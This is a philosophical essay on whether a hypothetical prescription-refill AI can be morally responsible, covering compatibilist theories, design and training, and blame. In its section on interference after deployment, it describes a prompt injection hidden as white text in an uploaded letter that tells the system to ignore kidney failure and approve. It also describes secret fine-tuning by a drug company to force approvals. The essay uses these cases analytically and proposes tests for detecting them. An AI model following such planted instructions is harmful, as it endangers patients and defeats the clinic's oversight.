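But a model can use information that it can't report in this way. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude answered "French", but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The passage's language clearly still influenced Claude, but through something other than the pattern it used to name the language.

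Approving a routine refill might be more like continuing the passage than naming its language. When the researchers removed the most active readable patterns throughout a text, Claude could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it almost completely lost its ability to reason in several steps. If the refill system approves routine requests in a similarly automatic way, it may never be able to report some of what influences its decisions. That would explain the gaps in its reasoning without assuming that it tried to hide anything.

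Medical dangers can become reportable, however. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a drug without seeming to realise it, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared among the readable patterns while Claude was still reading the message. If "dangerous" had appeared while the refill system read the nurse's note, and the system had still approved the refill, that would look more like disregarding a danger than overlooking one. We could conclude less from the word's absence, because Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as approximate and incomplete.

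### When an internal cause is a reason

Even if we find the internal state that caused a decision, it may not be the system's reason for that decision. Donald Davidson, who held that reasons are causes, raised the same problem about people. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go, and they caused the fall, but he didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly how a desire and belief must cause an action to count as the reason for it.

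The refill system could have one as well. Suppose the model recognises an allergy and writes about it at such length that it exceeds the clinic's time limit, so the software records a refusal by default. The allergy is a good reason to refuse, and the model's representation of it caused the refusal, but the system didn't refuse for that reason. Someone who checked only the final output of a replay would count this as a success. Sartorio's requirement that an absence cause an act in the right way faces the same difficulty, because the absence of an allergy would help cause an approval only by keeping the text short.

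Researchers can at least rule out some deviant chains. The assessor could lift the time limit and see whether the model still refuses. To test whether the decision depends on the content of the representation, the assessor could also change the represented allergy to a harmless one and see whether the model then approves. The climber's fear loosens his grip without any further decision. A system whose refusals depended on the details of the danger would be much less like him.

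Some people would deny that anything a language model writes expresses a reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* calls it unlikely that models' explanations come from genuine introspection, and Lindsey points out that training data contains many human examples for a model to imitate. On this view, "dose within limit" only looks like a reason because pharmacists write such things. The view is probably right about many explanations, but we can test it one statement at a time. The system's remark about the dose matches a consideration that affected its decision, while its remark about allergies is misleading. Even a system that stated its reasons correctly might not be answerable for them, a possibility that the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* raises for language models.

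Internal evidence can also help the assessor choose between the two explanations of the refill system's aim. The assessor could identify the internal pattern that the model produces when unrelated stories describe danger to a person, then add that pattern while the model processes a harmless record. If the model then refuses, and random patterns of the same strength don't have this effect, its refusals depend at least partly on representing danger. That would favour the explanation that it aims to protect patients but reads notes badly. If each warning on the form instead leads to refusal by its own path, with no shared representation of danger, the other explanation fits better. Even with this evidence, the assessor would have to assume that a state that works like this counts as an aim.

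## Judging the effect of design and training on responsibility

Suppose two clinics run refill systems with identical weights. The first system got its weights by training on pharmacists' past decisions. A murderer calculated the second system's weights so that it would approve a particular patient's refill, and he happened to arrive at the same numbers. Both systems compute the same output for every record, so an assessor cannot tell them apart by replaying decisions or probing the networks. If the murderer's plan excuses his system, the assessor has to ask whether training excuses the other one.

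### Diana's zygote and Professor Plum

In Alfred Mele's best-known example of a planned agent, a goddess named Diana knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, that she knows will grow into a man who brings it about. The man, Ernie, grows up healthy, rational and self-controlled. Thirty years later he deliberates, concludes that a certain act is best, and does it. Mele also allows us to suppose that Diana planned everything else Ernie does.

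Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, examines the argument that Mele builds on this story:

1. Ernie is not free and not responsible for anything, because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe.
2. If the universe is deterministic, it makes no significant difference to freedom or responsibility whether a zygote comes about in Diana's way or in the normal way.
3. Therefore, determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

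Mele defends premise 2 by imagining another deterministic universe, in which the same zygote forms naturally and Ernie lives exactly the same life. In both universes, Ernie has no control over his zygote, his surroundings or the laws of nature. Mele doesn't accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about premise 1.

Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion in smaller steps with his four-case argument. In each case, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions and is not driven by an irresistible desire.

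- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists directly produce Plum's selfish reasoning when he is an adult.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life, so that he would often reason selfishly and would eventually decide to kill White.
- **Case 3:** Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- **Case 4:** Plum grew up normally in a deterministic universe.

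Pereboom then argues as follows:

1. Plum is not responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between one case and the next is relevant to responsibility.
3. Therefore, Plum is not responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else whose actions are determined.

Pereboom thinks it can't matter whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before the killing. In his view, the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

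The refill system's training looks most like Case 3. But if these arguments succeed, they excuse every pharmacist whose actions are determined, as well as the machine. Excusing only the machine would require a relevant difference between design and ordinary development, and both arguments depend on there being none.

### What Diana's plan adds to determinism

Many compatibilists reply that Ernie is responsible after all. Sartorio compares his story with Lightning Strike, a version in which lightning, rather than a goddess, produces the zygote. We are much less tempted to excuse Ernie in this version, though his actions are just as determined. This suggests our reaction to the original story comes from the goddess's planning, not from determinism.

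Mele objects that an agnostic, someone undecided about whether determined agents can be responsible, has no reason to grant that Ernie is responsible after the lightning strike. Sartorio can answer that her comparison doesn't require the agnostic to grant this. If the agnostic is inclined to excuse Ernie only when Diana is in the story, the story is poor evidence that determinism rules out responsibility, and the agnostic should remain undecided.

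In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer begins with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, whose contraception fails. They have Ernie, who performs the same act thirty years later. His parents' wish to avoid a pregnancy obviously has no bearing on whether he is responsible for the act. Fischer then changes the parents' state of mind. First they want a baby, then they want a particular kind of baby, and finally they time their intercourse with the intention that their son will perform this act. Fischer thinks none of these changes affects Ernie's responsibility, because it depends on facts much closer to the act. If he is right, Diana's intentions don't affect Ernie's responsibility either.

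He makes the same point with the example of a fertility clinic where a random-number generator selects which of two women receives a zygote. A robot with no aims puts it into Mary. If Diana secretly does the robot's job, with detailed plans for the child, the zygote and the child's later life can still be the same.

Fischer admits that someone could start with Diana's case and reason in the other direction, concluding that John and Mary's son isn't responsible either. He calls this a "dialectical stalemate" because neither starting point has independent support, so his argument defends compatibilism but doesn't prove it.

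Kearns asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If the answer is determinism alone, the first premise assumes the conclusion. If manipulation is part of the answer, then ordinary determined people, whom nobody manipulates, differ from Ernie in a way that matters. Patrick Todd replies that Diana only helps us see that Ernie is unfree, while determinism makes him so. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, finds this odd, because if the part of the story that prompts our judgment doesn't make it true, we should trust the judgment less.

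Schlosser also describes a version of the case in which Diana's plan mostly fails. Ernie becomes a rational adult but does many things that she neither planned nor foresaw. An agnostic might well hold him responsible for those things, even though they are all determined. The refill system's approval resembles these actions, since its makers presumably wanted it to refuse dangerous drugs.

His main target is the claim that Diana's way of making a zygote is no different from the normal way. She couldn't have put the zygote just anywhere. For her plan to work, its properties had to fit every situation that Ernie would meet for thirty years. Schlosser separates three kinds of situation:

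- **Formative** situations shape a person in ways for which they clearly aren't responsible, as much of childhood does.
- **Transformative** situations change a person in ways for which they are partly responsible.
- **Eliciting** situations only bring out the character that a person already has.

If Diana arranges one situation in which an adult called Eduard breaks a promise, he still seems responsible, because he is the kind of person who breaks promises. If she instead arranges all his formative and transformative situations so that he will do certain things, Schlosser's intuition is that he isn't responsible. Ernie's position is similar to Eduard's in this second case, unlike that of ordinary people in a deterministic world.

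If Schlosser's argument works, it achieves more than a stalemate, because his opponent can no longer infer from Ernie's case that no one in a deterministic universe is responsible. But in Mele's second universe, the zygote fits its surroundings just as exactly, and the only difference is that nobody intended it to. Schlosser therefore has to hold that a planner's intentions matter, which Fischer denies.

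### Whether an agent's past matters

Non-historical compatibilists think that responsibility depends only on what an agent is like when it acts. Frankfurt and Gary Watson hold this view and accept that a manipulator could create a responsible agent. Historical compatibilists think that the agent must also have come to be like that in an acceptable way.

*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) recounts Mele's example of two philosophers, Ann and Beth, which he uses to support the historical view. Ann has always loved hard work. Beth has wider interests, and her dean wants her to be more like Ann. He hires scientists who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully approves of doing so. Mele thinks that Beth, unlike Ann, has lost her autonomy. Since the two are now psychologically alike, he concludes that the difference lies in their pasts.

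Frankfurt and Watson have to say that Beth is as responsible as Ann, which many philosophers find hard to accept. By the same reasoning, they have to judge the two clinics' systems alike. Sartorio's claim that acts with the same causes are equally free does not settle the systems' case, because the two approvals have different remote causes.

A historical compatibilist needn't excuse every designed agent. Beth had values of her own before the scientists overrode them, but Ernie had none for Diana to override. Mele therefore recommends that compatibilists count Ernie as responsible. Fischer takes a similar position on Plum. He thinks Plum's way of reasoning isn't his own in Case 1, because the neuroscientists interfere, but can still be his own in Case 2, where they gave it to him at the start.

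### Robots with every capacity and the wrong past

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that a robot couldn't be responsible even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires, because engineers would have given it those capacities and its character. They regard this as closer to manipulation than to upbringing. They accept that a determined agent can be autonomous if its choices come from its own authentic goals and values, but they think that engineering prevents a robot's goals from being its own.

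They rely on Mele's historical account, which doesn't support their conclusion well. A newly built robot has no earlier values for engineers to override, so it is like Ernie rather than Beth. As Gudmunsen points out, they need a historical condition that rules out designed agents without also ruling out people, who didn't choose their genes or upbringing either.

Gudmunsen tried to supply one, starting from work by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. They define the causal source of an act as the cause most strongly and reliably connected with it across different circumstances. When I travel home, the source is normally my decision, because in many other circumstances I would still have gone if I had decided to and stayed if I hadn't. By this definition, Diana is the source of Ernie's acts.

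Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that a pothole might be the causal source of a crash even though a distracted driver is to blame for it. Gudmunsen therefore limits the test to other agents, so that someone is not responsible for an act if another agent's action is its causal source, even if the other agent didn't intend the act. Most people pass this test for most of what they do, because no parent or teacher controls them reliably enough to be the causal source of what they do.

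On this basis Gudmunsen concluded in 2023 that no existing artificial system is responsible for what it does, including systems produced by machine learning, because their designers' choices are the causal source of most of their actions. Artificial agents that evolved might be an exception. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, puts the emphasis elsewhere, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories, though some theories constrain their designers much more than others. The compatibilist positions above show how much the constraints can vary:

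- For Frankfurt and Watson, a designer has to build a system with the right internal structure. How it came to have that structure doesn't matter.
- For Fischer, the designer also has to leave the system able to make its way of deciding its own, and nobody may override it later.
- If another agent's causal role can excuse, the designer has to avoid being the best explanation of what the system does. This is a strange thing to ask of a designer, whose job is usually to make behaviour predictable.

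This is enough to answer the claim that engineering always removes responsibility. It doesn't show that the refill system is responsible, because the system may not have met a constraint it could have met.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also treats design as a kind of hidden manipulation, but allows for degrees of it. He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from shaping how they choose. If X secretly blocks every option except those that harm Z, Y may still be to blame for willingly picking one, but Y has an excuse if X makes Y unable to conceive of anything except harming Z. Courtenage thinks design usually shapes how a machine chooses, because designers give the machine its goals and its way of pursuing them. Adding randomness doesn't make the machine responsible, since the designers also decided that it would act on the random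 result.

Courtenage concedes, however, that a design might be too abstract to have this effect. In his example, a robot's makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from happy people. Above some threshold of generality, such a robot might be responsible for what it decides to do. He doesn't say where the threshold is, and whether the refill system reaches it depends on what training fixes in advance.

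### What a developer decides during training

Training usually works by gradient descent. In a simple version, the developer's software repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on a past record for which a pharmacist's decision is known.
2. Calculate the loss, a number that measures the model's error. If the pharmacist refused and the model gave refusal a probability of 0.3, a common measure gives −ln 0.3, or about 1.20.
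3. Calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss.
4. Move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

With θ for the weights, *L* for the loss and η for the size of the step, the update is

θ_new = θ_old − η∇*L*(θ_old).

After one update, the probability of refusal might be 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. The software then repeats the process with more records for a very large number of steps.

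| | Diana | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Specifies | Every atom of the zygote | The network's layout, the training records, the loss and the size of the steps |
| Foresees | Everything Ernie will do | Roughly how often the model will be right on records like those in its tests |
| Selects | The zygote that will do what she wants | The trained version that does best in those tests |

The developer knows far less than Diana about what the system will do, but controls training much more closely than parents control a childhood. A developer can choose nearly everything a model reads in training, or train a hundred versions and keep the best. Parents can't do either. Selection could even replace foresight. If the murderer had trained thousands of ordinary models and kept one that approved this patient's refill, he would have got what he wanted without choosing any weights. So the use of gradient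 descent doesn't by itself show that a design is abstract.

In Schlosser's terms, the training records are formative situations, and the developer chose nearly all of them. The patient's record is an eliciting situation, which the developer had never seen. Schlosser excuses Eduard only when Diana arranges his formative situations so that he will do certain things. The refill system's developer arranged them to produce good decisions in general, not to produce this bad approval, so Schlosser's reason for excusing Eduard does not apply here.

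Suppose that in almost every training record where a pharmacist refused, the danger appeared on the form. The model could then achieve a low loss while learning very little about nurses' notes. The developer would have caused the model's main weakness without intending or noticing it.

An assessor with enough computing power could test how much this choice of records explains by training the model ten more times on the same records, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the records, and counting how many versions approved this refill. If all ten did, and ten versions trained on records with more dangers in the notes all refused, the developer's choice would be a strong candidate for the causal source. If only one of the first ten approved it, the choice of records would explain much less.

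Even with the strongest result, people could still disagree about whether the system is excused. Gudmunsen's condition would excuse it, because the condition doesn't require the developer to have intended anything. Robyn Repko Waller, who defends a related condition, holds that another agent's intervention reduces blame for an act only if that agent effectively intended the act. Nobody at the developer intended this approval, so Waller's condition could excuse the murderer's system but not the trained one. That matches a common reaction to the two clinics, but it makes responsibility depend on what someone else intended long before the approval, as Fischer complains.

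### Could a trained system take responsibility?

Fischer and Ravizza also require that an agent take responsibility for its mechanism, which involves having an evidence-based view of itself. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) uses a similar requirement against language models, arguing that even compatibilist responsibility depends on an agent being able to regard its actions as its own, and that producing moral language doesn't show that a model can.

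Even if the refill system learned in training to claim responsibility, that isn't a decisive objection, because children also learn to take responsibility from adults who treat them as responsible. The requirement that an agent's view of itself be based on evidence matters more. Fischer and Ravizza included it partly to exclude someone whose view of himself was electronically implanted.

The assessor could show the system two versions of its log. In one, the pharmacy supplied the drugs that the system approved and withheld those it refused. In the other, a pharmacist decided every request without looking at the system's output. If the system's view of itself is based on evidence, it should conclude that its decisions affected patients only in the first version. If it claims responsibility in both, it is probably just repeating a phrase it has learned.

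Passing would still show only that the system can reach this view when somebody gives it a log. The refill system had no such log when it approved the request. The clinic never tells it what happens to its patients, and its weights no longer change. A system that remembered its decisions, learned how patients fared and changed its approach as a result would have a much better claim to have taken responsibility. It would at least satisfy the weaker version of the requirement, which leaves out blame.

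Someone could object that training also produced the standards by which such a system judges its own record. Courtenage makes this argument about machines that rewrite their own code: they use their design to evaluate that same design, so they never escape it. But a teenager who rethinks her upbringing also starts with standards it gave her. Unless the two cases differ in some further way, the objection applies to both.

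Ownership might distinguish the two clinics' systems in a way that Diana's story doesn't. Diana's plan leaves Ernie thirty years to grow up and take responsibility. The murderer delivers a finished system, and any view it has of itself is already in the weights he chose. Fischer could therefore excuse that system without excusing Ernie. The trained system would have a stronger claim to ownership only if it had formed its view of itself during training, in response to evidence.

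### Interference after the system is in use

A developer can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning is part of the refill system's design if it happens before the clinic combines the model with its own instructions, records and tools. If it happens later, it can override the system's settled way of deciding.

Suppose an employee of a drug company secretly fine-tunes the refill system to approve the company's drug no matter what the record contains. This is close to what the scientists did to Beth. If the system could be responsible at all, Mele and Fischer would have grounds to excuse it for these approvals. A non-historical theorist who requires responsiveness to reasons might reach the same verdict by testing the altered system, which no longer reacts to any danger when asked for this drug.

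Helpful updates raise a problem for historical theories. If the developer fine-tunes the system to read nurses' notes properly, it will recognise more reasons than before, but it will have had no more chance to consider the change than Beth did. If a theory counts overriding as such against ownership, it implies that the improved system doesn't yet own its way of deciding and would have to take responsibility again after each major update.

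A hardware fault might change the weights in the same way as the drug company's employee did. Mele thinks Beth would lose her autonomy even if an electrical field had accidentally altered her values. Gudmunsen disagrees and accepts that she would be as responsible as Ann, because no other agent would be the source of what she did next. On Gudmunsen's view, sabotage would excuse the refill system but a fault that made the same changes wouldn't, which is hard to believe if the system's decisions are the same in both cases.

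An attacker can also interfere without touching the weights, by hiding an instruction in something the model reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Suppose the form records another patient's kidney failure, which normally leads the system to refuse, but an uploaded letter contains a line in invisible white text telling it to ignore kidney problems and approve. The assessor can run three tests:

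- Delete the line and replay the request. If the system now refuses, the line made the difference.
- Restore the line, change it to cover all health problems, and add other dangers one at a time. If the system always approves, it isn't responding to medical reasons while it follows such a line.
- Change who appears to have written the line. If the system obeys only when the author seems to be a doctor, the attacker has deceived it, much as a forged letter might deceive a pharmacist. If it obeys anyone, its position is closer to hypnosis.

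Deception would give the system an excuse based on what it knew, and hypnosis would give it one based on its lack of control. On Sartorio's account, the second test is also relevant to what caused the approval, because a system that would have approved whatever the dangers wasn't acting on the absence of dangers. Either excuse applies only to requests that contain the line, whereas secret fine-tuning can affect every decision the system makes about a drug.

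### Questions about a system's history

Replays can't answer most questions about a system's past, so the assessor needs the developer's training records and a history of every later change. These are the main things to find out:

1. Did anyone intend this particular approval, or only a general kind of behaviour?
2. Which of the developer's choices would have changed the approval, and how often does retraining with the same choices produce it?
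3. How many trained versions did the developer discard, and what was the test for keeping this one?
4. Did anyone alter the system after it had a settled way of deciding?
5. Did anything in the input steer the system without being a reason for or against the refill?
6. Does the system see itself as the source of its decisions, and does that view change with the evidence?

The table shows what each position would do with the answers, assuming that both clinics' systems meet every other condition for responsibility.

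| Position | What matters in the past | Does training excuse the first clinic's system? | Does the murderer's plan excuse the second clinic's system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Watson | Nothing | No | No |
| Mele's advice to compatibilists | Whether anyone overrode values the system already had | No | No |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Whether the system took responsibility, and whether anyone interfered later | Not by itself | Probably, if its view of itself came ready-made |
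| Waller | Whether another agent effectively intended the approval | No | It reduces the blame |
| Schlosser | Whether someone arranged what formed the system so that it would act this way | Probably not | Probably |
| Gudmunsen (the 2023 condition) | Whether another agent's action is the causal source of the approval | Yes, if the developer's choices explain it best | Yes |
| Courtenage | How specific the design was | Yes, unless the design was abstract enough | Yes |
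| Hakli and Mäkelä | Whether engineers gave the system its character | Yes | Yes |
| Pereboom | Whether causes beyond the system's control determined the approval | Yes, as they would excuse a person | Yes, for the same reason |

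## Judging whether the system can be a target of blame

Even if the refill system responds to enough reasons and nothing in its training excuses it, many compatibilists would hesitate to blame it. When we blame a pharmacist, we usually assume that she can understand the complaint and say whether she stands by what she did. Compatibilists disagree about which abilities of this sort are necessary for responsibility, but they describe them clearly enough for an assessor to look for them in a machine.

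### Standing behind an act

In 1971, Frankfurt proposed that people differ from other animals because they have desires about which of their desires to act on. Wanting to take a drug is a first-order desire. Wanting that desire to be the one you act on is a second-order volition. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to stay clean, so when he gives in, he acts on a desire he disowns. The willing addict is content to act on his craving, and Frankfurt thinks he may be responsible for taking the drug even though he couldn't have resisted the craving. Frankfurt calls someone a wanton if he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

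The refill system looks like a wanton. Some entries in the record raise the score for "approve", others raise the score for "refuse", and the system chooses the option with the higher score. As far as we know, it has no preference about which entries influence its choice.

The clinic could add a review step, in which the model reads its draft decision and the reason for it, then confirms or changes the decision. To test whether this amounts to endorsement, the assessor could keep the record fixed and vary the reason in the draft. One draft could approve the refill because the dose is safe, and another because the doctor who requested it is important. If the model confirms both, the review is a formality. If it confirms the first and rejects the second, and does so consistently across many other records and wordings, something in the system favours acting on medical reasons over acting on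 rank, which is roughly what a second-order volition does in a person.

A system's statement, after the fact, that it approves of what it did is much weaker evidence. In Lindsey's experiments, a model accepted an out-of-place word as intentional after Lindsey injected the pattern for that word into its activations.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires. People can have desires about those too, so it isn't clear why second-order desires should count as more truly the agent's own. The refill system illustrates the problem, because its review step runs the same weights again, and the clinic could add a third run to review the second. Frankfurt later said that the series can stop when a person is satisfied with how her desires are arranged and has no wish to change them. The refill system has no such wish either, but only because it has no view on the matter.

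Watson's alternative distinguishes two systems in a person. The valuational system produces judgments about what is best to do, and the motivational system produces action. The two can conflict, as when a mother feels a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath but sees no value in doing it. On Watson's account, a free agent does what she values.

An assessor can look for such a gap by asking the model what ought to happen to a request and comparing the answer with its decision. The refill system predicted that it would refuse patients whose blood tests were out of date, and then approved them. It may value up-to-date tests and fail to act on that value, or it may only know what pharmacists value, as an anthropologist can describe a religion without believing in it. The evidence that it has values of its own would be stronger if its judgment had some influence on the decision,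 even when other factors outweighed it, and if it gave the same judgment to someone who obviously wanted a different answer.

Neither theory deals easily with the mistake that harmed the patient, since hardly anyone endorses or values overlooking a nurse's note. The philosopher Angela Smith argues that we may blame someone for forgetting a close friend's birthday, even though she didn't choose to forget, because what people notice and remember depends partly on what they care about. The refill system's neglect of notes might instead reflect where the dangers happened to appear in its training records. If it read notes more carefully before approving a strong painkiller than before approving a vitamin, its attention would at least depend on what was at stake.

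### Resentment and the objective stance

P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through people's feelings about how others treat them. In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, he called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and the like "reactive attitudes" because they respond to the good or ill will that someone shows. *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes two stances that he contrasted. From the participant stance, these attitudes are appropriate and their target is a full member of the moral community. From the objective stance, moral reactive attitudes are inappropriate, and we think about how to manage or treat the person.

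Strawson noticed that resentment fades for different reasons. If someone steps on my hand by accident, he has an excuse, but I could still resent him for something else. If he is a small child or severely psychotic, I stop regarding him as a proper target of resentment at all, at least for the time being. Determinism, if true, wouldn't show that everyone acts by accident or that everyone is a child. Strawson therefore thought it gave us no reason to abandon resentment, and he doubted that we could. By the same reasoning, if the refill system is exempt from blame, it must be because it lacks something that ordinary adults have.

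We have taken the objective stance toward the system in all the replays and probes so far. That does little to settle whether the system can be blamed, since a neurologist can study a patient's brain and later resent his rudeness.

People do get angry at machines. The Blog of the APA post questions whether this anger is always directed at the designers, and questions even more strongly whether anger at the machine is irrational. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) describes a second harm that victims can suffer when they don't know how to feel. We make sense of a harm partly by keeping or dropping our resentment as we learn more about who did it and why. A patient who can't do this with the refill system may suffer that second harm on top of the injury, whether or not anyone is in fact responsible.

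But the patient's resentment could be natural and still be a mistake. In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace asks when it is fair to hold someone to a moral demand. He answers that the person must be able to grasp and apply moral reasons and to govern her behaviour by them. He calls these abilities the powers of reflective self-control. They are general abilities, so a person keeps them even when she fails to use them, and Wallace argues that determinism doesn't take them away.

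These powers resemble Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity and reactivity, but Wallace considers the competence of the whole agent and requires the reasons to be moral. A system could recognise all 12 dangers on the clinic's list without understanding why injuring people is wrong. In a later essay (1987), Watson treated blame as a demand addressed to someone, which makes sense only if its target can understand the demand. The assessor therefore needs evidence that the system understands moral reasons and can find them in cases nobody has labelled as moral.

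### What tests of moral reasoning measure

Existing tests provide little evidence of that sort. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' ethical competence. They searched academic databases and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers, then classified each evaluation by its cases, the behaviour it tested and how it scored that behaviour.

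| Feature of the evaluation | Papers (of 69) |
|---|---|
| Asked for verdicts on cases | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for justifications | 33 |
| Measured consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested whether models could weigh the morally relevant features of a case | 23 |
| Tested whether models could tell that they needed more information | 3 |
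| Tested whether the justification really was the basis of the verdict | 0 |

A model can reach the right moral verdict and then add a justification that had nothing to do with it. Research on the faithfulness of models' reasoning has developed ways to check for this, but no paper in the survey had applied them to moral verdicts. This gap matters most to a theory that requires acting for moral reasons. The survey's searches ended in July 2025, and the number of papers was doubling about every 14 months, so someone may have run these checks since.

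Snoswell and colleagues also found that almost every evaluation used cases where researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the remaining 1%. Only one paper gave models a raw stream of information. The refill system could easily answer the question, "A patient with failing kidneys requests a drug that would harm her. Should you approve it?" It failed because the same fact was in a nurse's note among a lot of other text.

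One proposal is that a model should be reasonable in the way we expect of one another, rather than match a reference answer. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes reasonable mistakes. The refill system is inconsistent, because its response to the same danger often depends on where the danger is recorded. Missing a line in a long note is a fairly reasonable mistake, but refusing someone a refill because her record says she has no allergy is not.

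The survey doesn't claim that a model with these marks would be blameworthy, but they would be good evidence that it has the first of Wallace's powers. To judge whether it has the second, an assessor has to watch what the system does when it faces a decision, because, as Snoswell and colleagues note, models' understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict how they behave.

### Commitment and Keshet's argument

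Some people think that no test of this kind could show that a language model is responsible. The engineer Joseph Keshet argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that such models lack commitments. His argument concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. An agent can commit itself only if it has intrinsic intentionality and is capable of self-attributed action.
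3. Being an agent of this kind is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Transformers don't have intrinsic intentionality and aren't capable of self-attributed action, so they don't have free will in this sense.
5. Therefore, it is a mistake to hold transformers morally responsible.

Intentionality here means being about something. If I see a dog and think "There is a dog in the yard", my thought is about the dog, and it has that meaning for me. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If there is no dog, I am mistaken, but a thermometer with the wrong reading is just broken. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Self-attributed action means taking one's acts as one's own and being answerable for them. Someone who deceives a friend does this, but someone who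 knocks over a glass during an epileptic seizure doesn't.

Read charitably, Keshet's argument doesn't beg the question against compatibilists. They should still be wary of his first definition of free will, which is determining one's actions in a way "not reducible to external causation alone". If a person's whole life follows from events before her birth, her actions might fail this definition, and the argument would then assume that compatibilism is false. But Keshet goes on to say that free will doesn't depend on indeterminism, and he presents his account as compatible with the view that responsible acts need only the right sort of causes. The argument also doesn't need its third premise, since the conclusion follows from the first, second and fourth.

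The argument then depends on the fourth premise, and some of Keshet's support for it would count against people too. He says that the behaviour of these models comes from statistical correlations rather than from control that responds to reasons. But human behaviour comes from neurons firing, and compatibilists deny that this rules out responding to reasons. We can't tell from a description of the mechanism alone whether a system has that kind of control. The point about sampling is correct, but it doesn't apply to the refill system, which always picks the highest-scoring token.

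Keshet also says that models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and that sampling plays no part in training. This is out of date for many current models. In reinforcement learning, developers sample answers from the model, score them, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. These models therefore learn partly from the results of their own output, though it doesn't follow that they have commitments.

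Keshet needs the concept of intrinsic intentionality to exclude machines without excluding people. He relies on John Searle's claim that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols could get their meaning if they connect only to other symbols. Models that also process images are a harder case for him. He replies that their grounding is limited, because their descriptions often follow what the text makes likely rather than what is in the image. But this limitation is a matter of degree, and better training might reduce it. He is neutral about what intentionality ultimately consists in, so it is hard to say what a machine would need to qualify.

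His idea of commitment is easier to test. In one of his examples, a model asserts that people ought to keep their promises, later justifies breaking them, and can neither reconcile the two positions nor treat either as binding. The assessor could show a model two such conflicting outputs of its own and see whether it revises one, and whether the revision affects what it does next.

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a behavioural criterion. It starts from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's point that being committed to something isn't the same as being disposed to do it. A person can be committed to helping people in need and still do too little of it, provided they are ready to criticise themselves, or accept criticism, and to try to do better. Commitment isn't a disposition to acquire a disposition either, since someone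 who could easily get addicted to social media isn't thereby committed to scrolling.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks a system has a commitment if and only if it can keep doing as well as its resources allow by changing its strategy when its internal limits change. Suppose the clinic halves the refill model's space for written reasoning. A system committed to protecting patients should use the remaining space to check for the most likely dangers. If the model still restates the request first and runs out of space, its commitment is weak at best.

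An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to find beliefs inside the network first. But a chess program that searches fewer moves when memory runs short seems to do something similar. Fleig-Goldstein could say that the program is committed only to winning at chess, which isn't a moral norm. Even so, the program lacks the readiness to accept criticism that was the most plausible part of Bilgrami's description.

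### Moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. It would give to charity, insult people and apologise just as we do, without feeling guilt, pain or sympathy. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a creature couldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms can't be either, for the same reason.

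Véliz argues that acting for a moral reason requires caring about something, and that a being that feels nothing cannot care. If I ask a zombie to get off my foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, she doubts that my pain was its reason, because it has no idea what pain is like. She thinks some experience of pleasure and pain is necessary, but not experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

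If Véliz is right, all the theories considered so far omit a condition of responsibility, because a zombie would match a person in its responses to other reasons, its hierarchy of motives and the physical causes of its acts. Her argument doesn't count against compatibilism, since people whose acts are determined can still feel pain. She also says that we feel no moral outrage at algorithms because they couldn't have acted otherwise, given their design and input. That reason would also excuse people whose acts are determined, but her main argument doesn't depend on it.

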